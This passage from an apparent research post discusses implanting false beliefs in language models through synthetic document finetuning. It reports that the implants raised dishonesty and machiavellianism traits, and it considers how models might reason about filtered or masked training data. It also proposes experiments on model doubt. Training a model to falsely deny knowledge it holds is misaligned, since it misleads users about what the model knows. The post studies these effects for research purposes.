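The models' internal changes also suggest that implanted falsehoods did not make them doubt their training data. In the first experiment, the researchers measured changes in character traits using persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to those traits. Dishonesty, machiavellianism and overconfidence grew most, whereas a model that doubted its training should, if anything, become less confident. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed in most cases, but this is weaker evidence because a model can pick the right option while being less certain of it.

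### What a gap gives a model reason to doubt

A model that learns that its developers withheld material has reason to doubt that its knowledge is complete, but no similar reason to doubt that it is accurate. If developers filtered virology from its training data, the model may be missing many facts about viruses, but what it learned about baking is as reliable as before.

This distinction breaks down where a belief depends on silence. Take a model that considers a painkiller safe because it has never encountered a report of harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 per cent of such drugs carry a serious risk, and that an unfiltered collection of text would mention the risk 95 per cent of the time. The probability of a serious risk, given that the model has seen no report, is then

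(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 1.2 per cent

If the model finds out that its developers removed every report of drug risks, the absence of such reports is no longer evidence about the drug's safety, and the probability returns to 20 per cent. The model would need to revise its conclusion even if everything it had read about the drug were true. Doubts about completeness can therefore become doubts about accuracy, but only for conclusions the model drew from an absence of evidence, so it has no reason to question whether Canberra is the capital of Australia.

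Masked knowledge is less clear-cut. If developers train a model to say "I don't know" about facts it still has, they train it to make false statements about itself. A model that noticed this might reasonably distrust its other statements about what it knows but still trust the facts themselves.

### Testing doubt directly

No one appears to have tested either kind of doubt directly. Slocum and colleagues told models about SDF, but measured only whether the models kept the implanted claim. Højmark and colleagues looked for stated doubts only about the planted information. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues list training a model to withhold information as future work.

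A simple test would use three copies of a model that believes the 450°F claim. The researcher would tell the first copy that its developers planted the claim, tell the second that it came from an honest mistake in a cookbook, and tell the third nothing about it. All three would then answer questions on unrelated subjects, with the option of looking up each answer. If learning about the planted claim makes a model doubt its training data in general, the first copy should be less confident than the second and look up more answers. The comparison with the second copy is important because any correction might make a model more cautious.

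The researcher should also give the first message to a model with no implanted claim. If that model became just as cautious, the message alone would explain the change.

To test gaps, the researcher could tell a filtered model which topic its developers had removed, then ask it to state facts on several subjects and say whether its knowledge of each was complete. A model that reasoned well would become less sure that its knowledge of the removed topic was complete, but stay equally sure of the facts it did know. If its confidence in those facts also fell, it would be treating missing information as if it were false.
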